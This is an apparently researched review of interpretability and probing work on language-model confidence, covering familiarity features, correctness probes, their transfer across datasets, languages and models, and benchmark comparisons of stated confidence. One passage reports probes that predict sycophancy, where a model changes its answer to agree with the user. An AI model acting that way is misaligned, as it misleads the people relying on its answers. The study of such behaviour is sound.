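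The divisor also limits the length of the hidden state and the size of the logits. Without it, in the largest model, GPT-2 XL, unusual characters such as tabs raised the loss on single tokens to as much as 5 million in 3 of 10,000 texts. The average loss on that collection rose from 2.4 to 130, while the median hardly changed.

All these components act at the very end of the forward pass. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that they adjust the output but don't explain how a model arrives at a sense of its confidence while it answers. The signals they respond to must come from earlier layers. Repetition is one such signal, and surprise seems to be another. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) appended different next tokens to a fixed context and measured how output entropy, the average surprise expected from the next token, changed. The change was roughly proportional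 to how far the appended token's surprise exceeded the average expected before it. In a chat format, entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected.

### Features for known and unknown names

When a question is about a person or a film, another early signal in the network is whether the name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

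The team then searched for SAE latents that respond differently to known and unknown names, looking at the last token of each name. They scored each latent by the difference in how often it was active on the two groups, and kept those that scored well in the same direction on all four types of entity. The best latents were in the middle layers. One is active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. Llama 3.1 8B has similar latents.

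These latents affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the name's last token to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more strongly to known names. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction at the name, the heads attended to it less, even when the name was known. Adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. This suggests that familiarity could affect output confidence, since a model that retrieves less about a person has less information favouring any one answer. But the experiment measured attention, so it did not test whether retrieving less lowers output confidence.

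The same directions influence whether a chat model answers or declines. Gemma 2 2B declined nearly every question about unknown entities when the "unknown" direction was added to its hidden state, although the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. The directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so the chat model seems to reuse a signal that existed before chat training.

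### How a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the switch between answering and declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small closed model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that people can often interpret, and used it to find which features contributed to a given output token. They checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

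In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. Without the chat format, the model doesn't decline. It completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although the name is made up.

The switch responds to how familiar the name is, which isn't the same as having the answer:

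| Question | Familiar name? | Has the answer? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | yes | yes | "Basketball" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | no | no | declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson | no | no | declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | yes | apparently not | names a famous paper he didn't write |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher. His name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these suppressed the features that would have made the model decline. The model then plausibly guessed a famous paper from his field, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined instead. The reverse error should also be possible. If a name looks unfamiliar, a model might decline a question it could have answered.

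Here, "confident" means only that the model answered without hedging. We can't infer from that how much probability it gave to the title. Familiarity features mainly explain why a model answers at all. Entropy neurons affect how concentrated its probability is on one token, whether or not that token begins a refusal.

The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

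A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it, so a useful warning signal has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones among the questions the model does answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, just before the answer begins. The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent is active on phrases about undisclosed or unexplained facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

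## Can a trained probe predict success before the answer is written, and does it transfer?

Ferrando and colleagues searched for an error signal among latents that an autoencoder had already learned. A more direct method is to train a probe to predict whether the model's answer will be right. The probe's input is the hidden state recorded after the model has processed the question but before it has written anything.

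Papers often call the probe's score the model's confidence. But the training labels come from an answer key, so these probes predict correctness.

### How to train the probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest procedures:

1. Run each question through the model and save the hidden state at the last token, at several layers.
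2. Let the model answer, always choosing the most probable token, and grade the answer.
3. At each layer, average the states for the questions the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, $w$, is the direction from "wrong" to "right".
5. Score a new question by how far its state $h$ lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

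$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with state (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7. The two averages score 2.5 and −2.5, so this question looks like one the model will get right.

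The score is a distance, not a probability, so researchers have to convert it before they can calculate an ECE.

Logistic regression, the usual alternative, also produces a direction, but adjusts it to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. It can give a lot of weight to a dimension in which the two groups differ only slightly but consistently. The difference of averages can't do this. It needs little data; in *No Answer Needed*, 160 questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

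### Trivia, cities and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions, and set aside 10,000 questions to choose the best layer for each model. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

The study compared the probe with two other predictors, the model's stated confidence (0 to 100%) and an assessor. The assessor is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, but its only input is a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. All the probes and assessors were trained only on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

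| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, the assessor did better than the probe for five of the six models, so much of what the probe learned there may be which questions are hard. In wider benchmarks, too, a baseline that uses only the question's text matches many probes. The probe did better than the assessor on new kinds of question. Its direction still worked on cities and sums, while what the assessor learned from trivia transferred poorly to cities and not at all to sums.

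Stated confidence was a weak baseline, partly because some models hardly varied it. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.50 on four of the six sets, probably because the model gave nearly every question the same number. On sums, however, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat the probe (0.91 against 0.84). The comparison also leaves out the model's output probabilities, although the forward pass used for the probe provides them for the first token of the answer.

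Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the probe's failure on GSM8K, because the probe did well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the failure as a difference between recalling facts and arithmetic reasoning, but GSM8K problems also take several steps, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of them. A model can misread or miscalculate at any step, and its hidden state at the end of the question may contain little about steps it has not yet carried out.

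Some models wrote "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions had the lowest scores, below even the questions where the model guessed wrong. The team therefore suggests that the direction also captures confidence. This is plausible, but the training treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which would by itself lower those scores. Another hint is that many of the wrong birth years with the highest scores were close to the truth, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne.

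### Probes trained on mathematics and code

The trivia direction doesn't work on GSM8K, but a probe trained on mathematics problems can predict success on them. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on the model's states at the last few prompt tokens, which are part of the chat template. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the probes predicted whether a single answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for the 7B version. A classifier based on word frequencies in the question scored 0.64 for the 1.5B model and 0.68 for the 7B.

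The probe's predictions got worse when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for reasoning effort. As effort rose from low to high, the share of problems solved rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. With longer reasoning, more of the outcome depends on text that hasn't been written yet, and there were fewer failures to learn from. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the signal may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

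Lugoloobi and colleagues also checked whether the probes only measure how hard a problem is in general. They used 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, rated for difficulty by how students did on them. Probes predicted these human ratings (rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, and the gap between difficulty for students and difficulty for the model widened as reasoning effort increased.

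*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a coding task will pass its tests. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.66. So before training the probe, the study fit each dimension of the hidden state linearly on prompt length and subtracted the fit. The same step could control for output confidence, but the study applied it only to length.

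### What does the probe pick up?

A probe could work because the model has a separate mechanism for estimating its chance of success, or because the process of answering leaves traces that differ between success and failure. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

In one study, researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer's state to predict the fraction that were correct. If 15 of the 32 are correct, the target is 0.47. They then damaged the model and tested whether the answer and the probe's output got worse together.

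In one experiment, they took questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and replaced the embeddings of the name with zeros. The model then had no idea whom the question was about. Next they restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time. If the same parts of the network serve both purposes, a restoration that brings the probe's output halfway back to normal should also bring the probability of the right answer halfway back:

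$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the right answer's first token and $p$ is the probe's output. In most cases this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$. The important places were also mostly the same for $m$ and $p$. They were the name's tokens in early layers and the last token in later layers.

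In another experiment, the team switched off whole attention or MLP layers, one at a time. Layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe. This relationship was stronger than chance would explain in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations, but it explained a median of only 33% of the variation.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal comes mainly from the question-answering process itself. Some overlap between the two was unavoidable because the probe read the final hidden state, which also determines the next token, so anything that scrambles this vector will tend to disturb both the probe and the answer. A probe on a middle layer would have been a harder test. Still, the results make it unlikely that these probes depend on a self-assessment mechanism elsewhere in the network.

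The probe's output and the probability of the right answer did not always rise together. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google". Questions that the model got confidently wrong would have been the most interesting for detecting mistakes, but the team had to exclude them because there was no right answer to restore.

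### Reading the first token of the answer

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked slightly later, at the first token of the answer. They trained random forests for six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and MMLU, and summarise their accuracy as about 75%. Always predicting the more common outcome, whether a correct or an incorrect answer, would have been about 63% accurate on TriviaQA and 62% on MMLU.

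| Average over the six models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Logit lens features, all layers | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The paper describes hidden states as nearly as good as the logit lens features. That is true for accuracy, but the gap in AUROC is 0.10 or more. The lens features contain more information, because they include the entropy at every layer and the rank and probability of the chosen token, and they also cover the later tokens of the answer. A random forest may also be a poor tool for raw hidden states, because it splits on one number at a time and their signal is spread over thousands of numbers.

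The most important lens features were the entropy and the chosen token's probability at the final layer, both of which measure output confidence. But classifiers that used only the earlier layers had higher AUROCs than those that used only the final layer. The earlier-layer classifiers also had dozens of times more features, so the comparison doesn't show that any single earlier layer is more informative.

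Liu and colleagues also tested a feature that measures how much each layer's MLP changes the logit lens's prediction, based on the idea that a model retrieves the facts it knows in its MLPs. The feature had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but was close to chance on MMLU (0.54 to 0.56). This suggests that how well the feature predicts success depends on whether the model has to name the answer or pick a letter.

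### From one dataset to another

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied transfer in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a TruthfulQA question with a prepared answer, either true or a common misconception, and recorded the model's internal state at the end of the answer. From that state, the probes distinguished true answers from misconceptions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. Because they use the state at the end of a prepared answer, these probes don't predict success in advance.

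To find out how many dimensions the signal needs, they compressed the hidden states to a few dimensions, chosen to vary as closely as possible with the labels, and trained a probe on those. The probe did best with 2 to 8 dimensions on every model. On GPT-2, its score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra ones mostly added noise. The ordinary probe on GPT-2's full state reached 0.80, so three dimensions hold most of the signal but not quite all of it. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that in a small Gemma model, a few dozen directions kept most of a probe's performance on its own dataset, but the probe did much worse when transferred to rarer facts.

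Within the compressed space, a trained classifier did no better than checking whether the true or the false average was closer. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states also affected what the model wrote. In Qwen2-7B, 61% of answers were wrong at the strongest push towards "false" and 52% at the strongest push towards "true". Random directions changed the share of wrong answers by less than one percentage point.

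The internal method had an advantage over output-based scores only on misconceptions. One output-based score, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48, against 0.93 for the internal method, which uses the distance to the two averages. On three sets of ordinary questions, P(True) had 0.93 to 0.95 and the internal method 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues explain that models state misconceptions confidently, so the output reflects what the model believes rather than whether it is true.

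They also found semantic entropy weak on TruthfulQA (0.55 to 0.60 in four models), but this result is less informative. Each question came with both a true and a false answer, and semantic entropy normally depends only on the question, so it would give both answers the same score.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone were close to useless on other datasets. The table gives average AUROCs on three of them. The last column is for probes trained on several datasets at once and tested on one left out of training.

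| Model | On TruthfulQA | Elsewhere, trained on TruthfulQA | Elsewhere, trained on several sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (three sizes) | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Joint training helped every model except the GPT-2 models, for which it made practically no difference. These are both the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so it isn't clear whether size or instruction tuning matters.

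When the team fitted a new probe on each dataset, it worked there, so the signal was present even where transfer failed. On HaluEval, a fifth dataset, TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval probe directions were nearly at right angles. The team left HaluEval out of the averages in the table because its format is so different, and this omission makes transfer look somewhat better than it was.

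Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, by contrast, got good transfer from a single dataset, TriviaQA, which covers many subjects. TruthfulQA collects one unusual kind of error, and the narrower datasets in *No Answer Needed* also often transferred badly. The two studies also measured different things. A probe applied before the answer can use how familiar the subject seems, which matters for facts of every kind. When the probe is applied after a prepared answer, it needs a signal that distinguishes true from false statements about the same subject.

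How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred correctness probes between three datasets in a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. The Llama probes kept 81% of this margin on new datasets. The Gemma probes had a larger margin than the Qwen probes on their original datasets, but both fell below the guessing baseline on new ones.

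### From one language to another

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on French questions and tested it, unchanged, in five other languages. The probe first takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers, with weights that it learns, and then applies logistic regression. The team tried it both before the answer and after it. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of the same questions in many languages:

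| Test language | Before the answer | After the answer | After, trained on that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The probe lost almost no discrimination when transferred to Spanish but a lot when transferred to Japanese. The paper reports that discrimination broadly declines with linguistic distance, although on this set the probe did better in Russian, which uses a different script, than in English. On a second set, based on MMLU, the post-answer probe scored between 0.72 and 0.75 in all five new languages.

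The signal was strongest in the middle layers, where earlier research had found that models represent different languages in similar ways. Removing those layers from the average made the probe worse. Removing late layers sometimes improved it, probably because they contain more information specific to French.

Reading the state after the answer gave better discrimination, while the probe before the answer was better calibrated in new languages.

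Kyriakou and colleagues consider calibration the probe's most consistent advantage over other methods. The length-adjusted probability of the answer scored 0.81 at ranking answers in both Spanish and Japanese, about the same as the probe in Spanish and much better in Japanese. But its ECE in Spanish was 0.61, against 0.20 for the probe. This comparison favours the probe, which had learned from French labels that Qwen3 8B is usually wrong on MKQA. The same labels could have been used to recalibrate the answer probability. The model got 18% of the Spanish questions right, so giving every answer a score of zero would have produced an ECE of 0.18, slightly better than the probe's.

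Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between English and Arabic in six models. They didn't use the hidden states directly. While the model writes its answer, their method measures how much the hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, adds statistics of the token probabilities, and passes all of this to a small neural network that predicts whether the answer is a hallucination. The datasets were TruthfulQA, its Arabic translation and HalluScore, a set of Arabic questions. These AUROCs are averages over the six models:

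| Training set | Test: TruthfulQA (English) | Test: TruthfulQA (Arabic) | Test: HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (English) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (Arabic) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Changing the language usually lowered probe performance more than changing the dataset within Arabic, but the effect varied widely between models. When probes trained on English were tested on Arabic, the score for Phi-4-mini did not drop (0.78), while the scores for two models built for Arabic fell to chance or below (0.51 and 0.43).

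Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did slightly better on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore. The team suggests that TruthfulQA provides cleaner examples. But HalluScore contains very few truthful answers to test on. For Phi-4-mini, 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinations, so a detector that labels every answer a hallucination gets an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.77%. Phi-4-mini's HalluScore-trained detector got exactly that score in all six runs. The model's apparent gain from 0.57 to 0.72 therefore depends on how the detectors ranked nine truthful answers.

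*Shared Doubt* gives stronger evidence that correctness signals can transfer across languages, because it used thousands of questions per language, while Alansari and colleagues used about 600 for training and 200 for testing. The results are compatible, though. The signals transfer well between French and Spanish, but unreliably between languages as different as French and Japanese or English and Arabic.

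### From one model to another

A probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, so a probe trained on one model can't be applied to another whose hidden state has a different width. It also fails when the widths match. Each model's training starts from random numbers, so the 17th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 17th number in another's.

Suppose model A's activations average (1, 0) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong ones, while model B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The signal is equally clear in both models, but a probe trained on A measures only the first axis, so it gives both of B's averages a score of zero. Bakker and Louizos (2026) confirmed this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B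 and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers.

Most studies therefore train a new probe for each model and compare the AUROC, the relative depth of the best layer, the number of dimensions the signal needs and how well it transfers between datasets. When Cho and colleagues call the structure common to their models, they mean that these results are similar. Their probes didn't transfer from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B or back (0.44 to 0.48).

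Bakker and Louizos avoid the problem by changing the probe's input. They run a few hundred shared examples, called anchors, through every model. They then represent each new question as a list of the angles between its hidden states and those of the anchors. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the angles, and the list has the same length in every model. Wolfram and Schein used the same principle when they compared neighbours instead of vectors.

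The trivia probes predicted which option was right, not whether the model would choose it. After transfer, their AUROCs were close to those of a model's own probes on two of three benchmarks. Only the mathematics experiment predicted the model's own success, using the first 128 tokens of each solution. In that test, probes from other models had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for a model's own. Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed (0.52), although a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself had an AUROC of about 0.79.

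Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead rotate one model's space to fit the other's. They run the same 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, collect the hidden states in matrices $A$ and $B$, and look for the rotation $R$ that brings them closest together:

$$\min_R \lVert AR - B\rVert \quad \text{with} \quad R^\top R = I$$

They then apply this rotation to the probe. Among six models, the probe based on the difference of averages transferred best. Logistic regression was often better in the original model, but it relied more on directions in which the states vary little, and those match poorly between models. Mappings more flexible than a rotation fitted the sentences better but transferred probes worse, because they distorted the directions the probes used.

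Probes transferred well between models when the label was a property of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, but less well when it described what the model does. Alpman and Altun tested the second case with sycophancy, where the probe predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. On transfer, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the difference-of-averages probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. This was partly because the models gave in on different prompts, so a probe trained on one model was still predicting that model's behaviour when applied to another. Correctness probes face the same problem when two models get different questions wrong.

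## What do benchmarks show when confidence signals are compared side by side?

To compare confidence signals fairly, researchers have to measure them all on the same answers, and they should fix the rules before seeing the results. Ghosh and colleagues did both for stated confidence, sampling agreement and probes on hidden states. They pre-registered the test, writing their hypotheses, pass marks and checks into a protocol before running it.

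They used five Qwen2.5 models: instruction-tuned versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the base version of the largest. The questions came in six tiers:

- PopQA, a set of factual questions, supplied two tiers, one about its most popular fifth of subjects and one about its least popular fifth.
- SimpleQA supplied short factual questions designed to trip models up.
- GSM8K supplied grade-school word problems.
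- MATH supplied two tiers of mathematics problems, one easy (levels 1–2) and one hard (levels 4–5).

There were 30 pairings of a model with a tier, called "cells". Each cell had 500 questions, with 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing.

The probes predict disagreement among ten sampled answers, not correctness. A question was labeled "inconsistent" if the semantic entropy of its answers was above the median for its cell, and a logistic regression predicted this label from the hidden state at the last prompt token.

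Only one of the five hypotheses got any support:

| Subject of the hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Three ways of asking for confidence rank the answers similarly | Falsified |
| Sampling agreement is the best calibrated signal, then the probe, then stated confidence | Falsified |
| Stated confidence departs from the other signals in distinct patterns that depend on the question | Not supported |
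| How well stated confidence matches the other signals in the base and instruction-tuned 7B models | Not testable |
| Probes work from an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported |

The test of the third hypothesis shows how a cutoff can create a pattern. Ghosh and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as high and found 90 answers with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and only 9 with the reverse. These counts make the models seem to hedge too much, but in eight of the nine cells recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5, so the reverse could not occur there. Without the cutoff, the average difference between the two scores was −0.006.

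The fourth comparison failed because the base model described its confidence almost entirely with two labels, "certain" and "no idea". The protocol excluded any signal with fewer than three values.

### Where probes start to work

The pre-registered depth test used probes at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of layer depth. A cell's onset was the first depth at which the probe's AUROC reached 0.65. On average, onset was 13.6 percentage points deeper for reasoning than for recall (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 27.3), which met the pass rule.

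The team itself considered this result fragile. Onsets took only three values, a stricter significance test gave p = 0.052, and removing two GSM8K cells cut the gap to 6.1 points. They therefore repeated the test at 21 depths, 5% apart, and required an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two depths in a row. They fixed these rules before the rerun but after seeing the first results, so the finer test was not pre-registered. It produced the headline figures of 7% and 28%:

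| | Recall (11 cells) | Reasoning (13 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Average onset | 7% | 28% |
| Median onset | 5% | 30% |
| Range of onsets | 5–15% | 5–60% |
| Probe AUROC at onset, average | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Probe AUROC at its best depth, average | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| AUROC of a word-count model, average | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The gap was now 21.3 points (9.7 to 33.1), or 12.6 points (1.3 to 25.8) without GSM8K. Onsets came at 5 to 15% of depth for the hard MATH problems and at 30 to 60% for the much easier GSM8K problems, which doesn't fit the idea that harder reasoning needs more layers. Larger models didn't have reliably earlier onsets.

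### How much the wording gives away

The last row of the table undermines the recall result. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) counts the words in a question and gives more weight to those that few questions contain. A classifier that used only these weighted counts, with no access to the Qwen model, did at least as well as the probe at its onset in 9 of the 11 recall cells.

This is possible because some types of question produce more varied answers than others. PopQA builds its questions from templates, such as "What is X's occupation?" and "Who was the director of X?". If a model's answers vary more for directors than for occupations, the word "director" alone helps predict how varied the answers will be. A hidden state from layer 1 or 2 may contain little more than the type of question.

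So the early onsets show only that something predictive of disagreement has reached the last token within the first two layers. They don't show that the model has checked by then whether it can recall a fact. Later layers may add more, since the best probes averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for word counts. But this comparison favours the probes, because the table includes a cell only if the probe beat the word-count model at some depth.

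The question's wording may also explain much of the gap between recall and reasoning. In 18 of the 24 cells, the word-count model itself scored above 0.65, and the average onset in those cells was 10%. The average was 42.5% in the other six, which are all reasoning cells and include the four GSM8K cells. Among the 18, onset was still earlier for recall than for reasoning (7% against 16%), but the difference comes from two of the seven reasoning cells. A better definition of onset would be the first depth at which a probe clearly outscores a model given only the question's text.

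The same problem affects probes that predict correctness. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, gave questions to a text model with 23 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. A model that small is very unlikely to contain the answers, but its output can reflect the subject and type of question. If Llama is better at science than at history, the subject alone predicts some of its errors. The type of question also helps, because questions with two options are easier to get right by guessing.

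Seo and colleagues then made sure that the training and test questions came from different subject areas. These are the AUROCs for two of the datasets, ParaRel (short facts) and Explain (longer answers):

| Test | Question text only | Probe on hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original split | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Explain, original split | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
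| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The probes performed much worse on new subjects, though still better than the text baseline. Seo and colleagues interpret the difference in AUROC as the contribution of the model's own state. But AUROCs don't add up. If the text and the model's state each had an AUROC of 0.80, and their scores were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, together they would reach 0.88. Subtracting the text's AUROC would leave only 0.08 for the model's state, so a strong text baseline makes the model's contribution look smaller than it is. A better test is to add the hidden state to the text baseline and measure the improvement on held-out questions.

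A confidence score can look excellent without reflecting anything about the particular answer. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a score based only on question difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same value.

Even cruder baselines sometimes beat a probe. The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues usually beat word counts on mathematics, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B's single answers, question length scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. A probe that beats one text baseline also may not beat the others. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, a probe beat TF-IDF by 0.118 in AUROC but did not beat every method that read the visible text.

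### Three ways of asking for confidence

Ghosh and colleagues asked each model for its confidence in three formats:

- Format A asked for a whole number from 0 to 100.
- Format B offered five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".
- Format C let the model answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2, and a pass scored 0.

If all three signals measured the same confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. The protocol required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each pair, but the correlations were 0.13 for numbers and labels, −0.07 for numbers and passing, and 0.25 for labels and passing.

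The numerical confidence ratings were the least useful. Of 15,000 ratings, 87% were 90 or higher. Under Format C's scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right is above 2/3, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

Ties made the 0.60 target hard to reach for some pairs. Suppose Format A only separated the one in eight answers rated below 90 from the rest, and the model passed on 27% of all questions. The correlation would be just 0.62 even if the model passed on every question with a rating below 90. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) avoids rank correlations between formats because bunched ratings produce so many ties. But ties alone don't explain a correlation of −0.07.

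Other small models also bunch their stated confidences. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven of them 524 trivia questions, and on average 92% of their stated confidences were 95 or higher. Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases, from "no chance" to "almost certain", but with that prompt, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. Comparing formats therefore requires holding the answer fixed. Kim and Kang did this and still found that the way each score was measured affected whether stated or token-based confidence looked better.

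Larger models also tend to state the same few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. Gemini stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. The ratings still helped predict which answers were correct, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88. In every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than one from 0 to 100.

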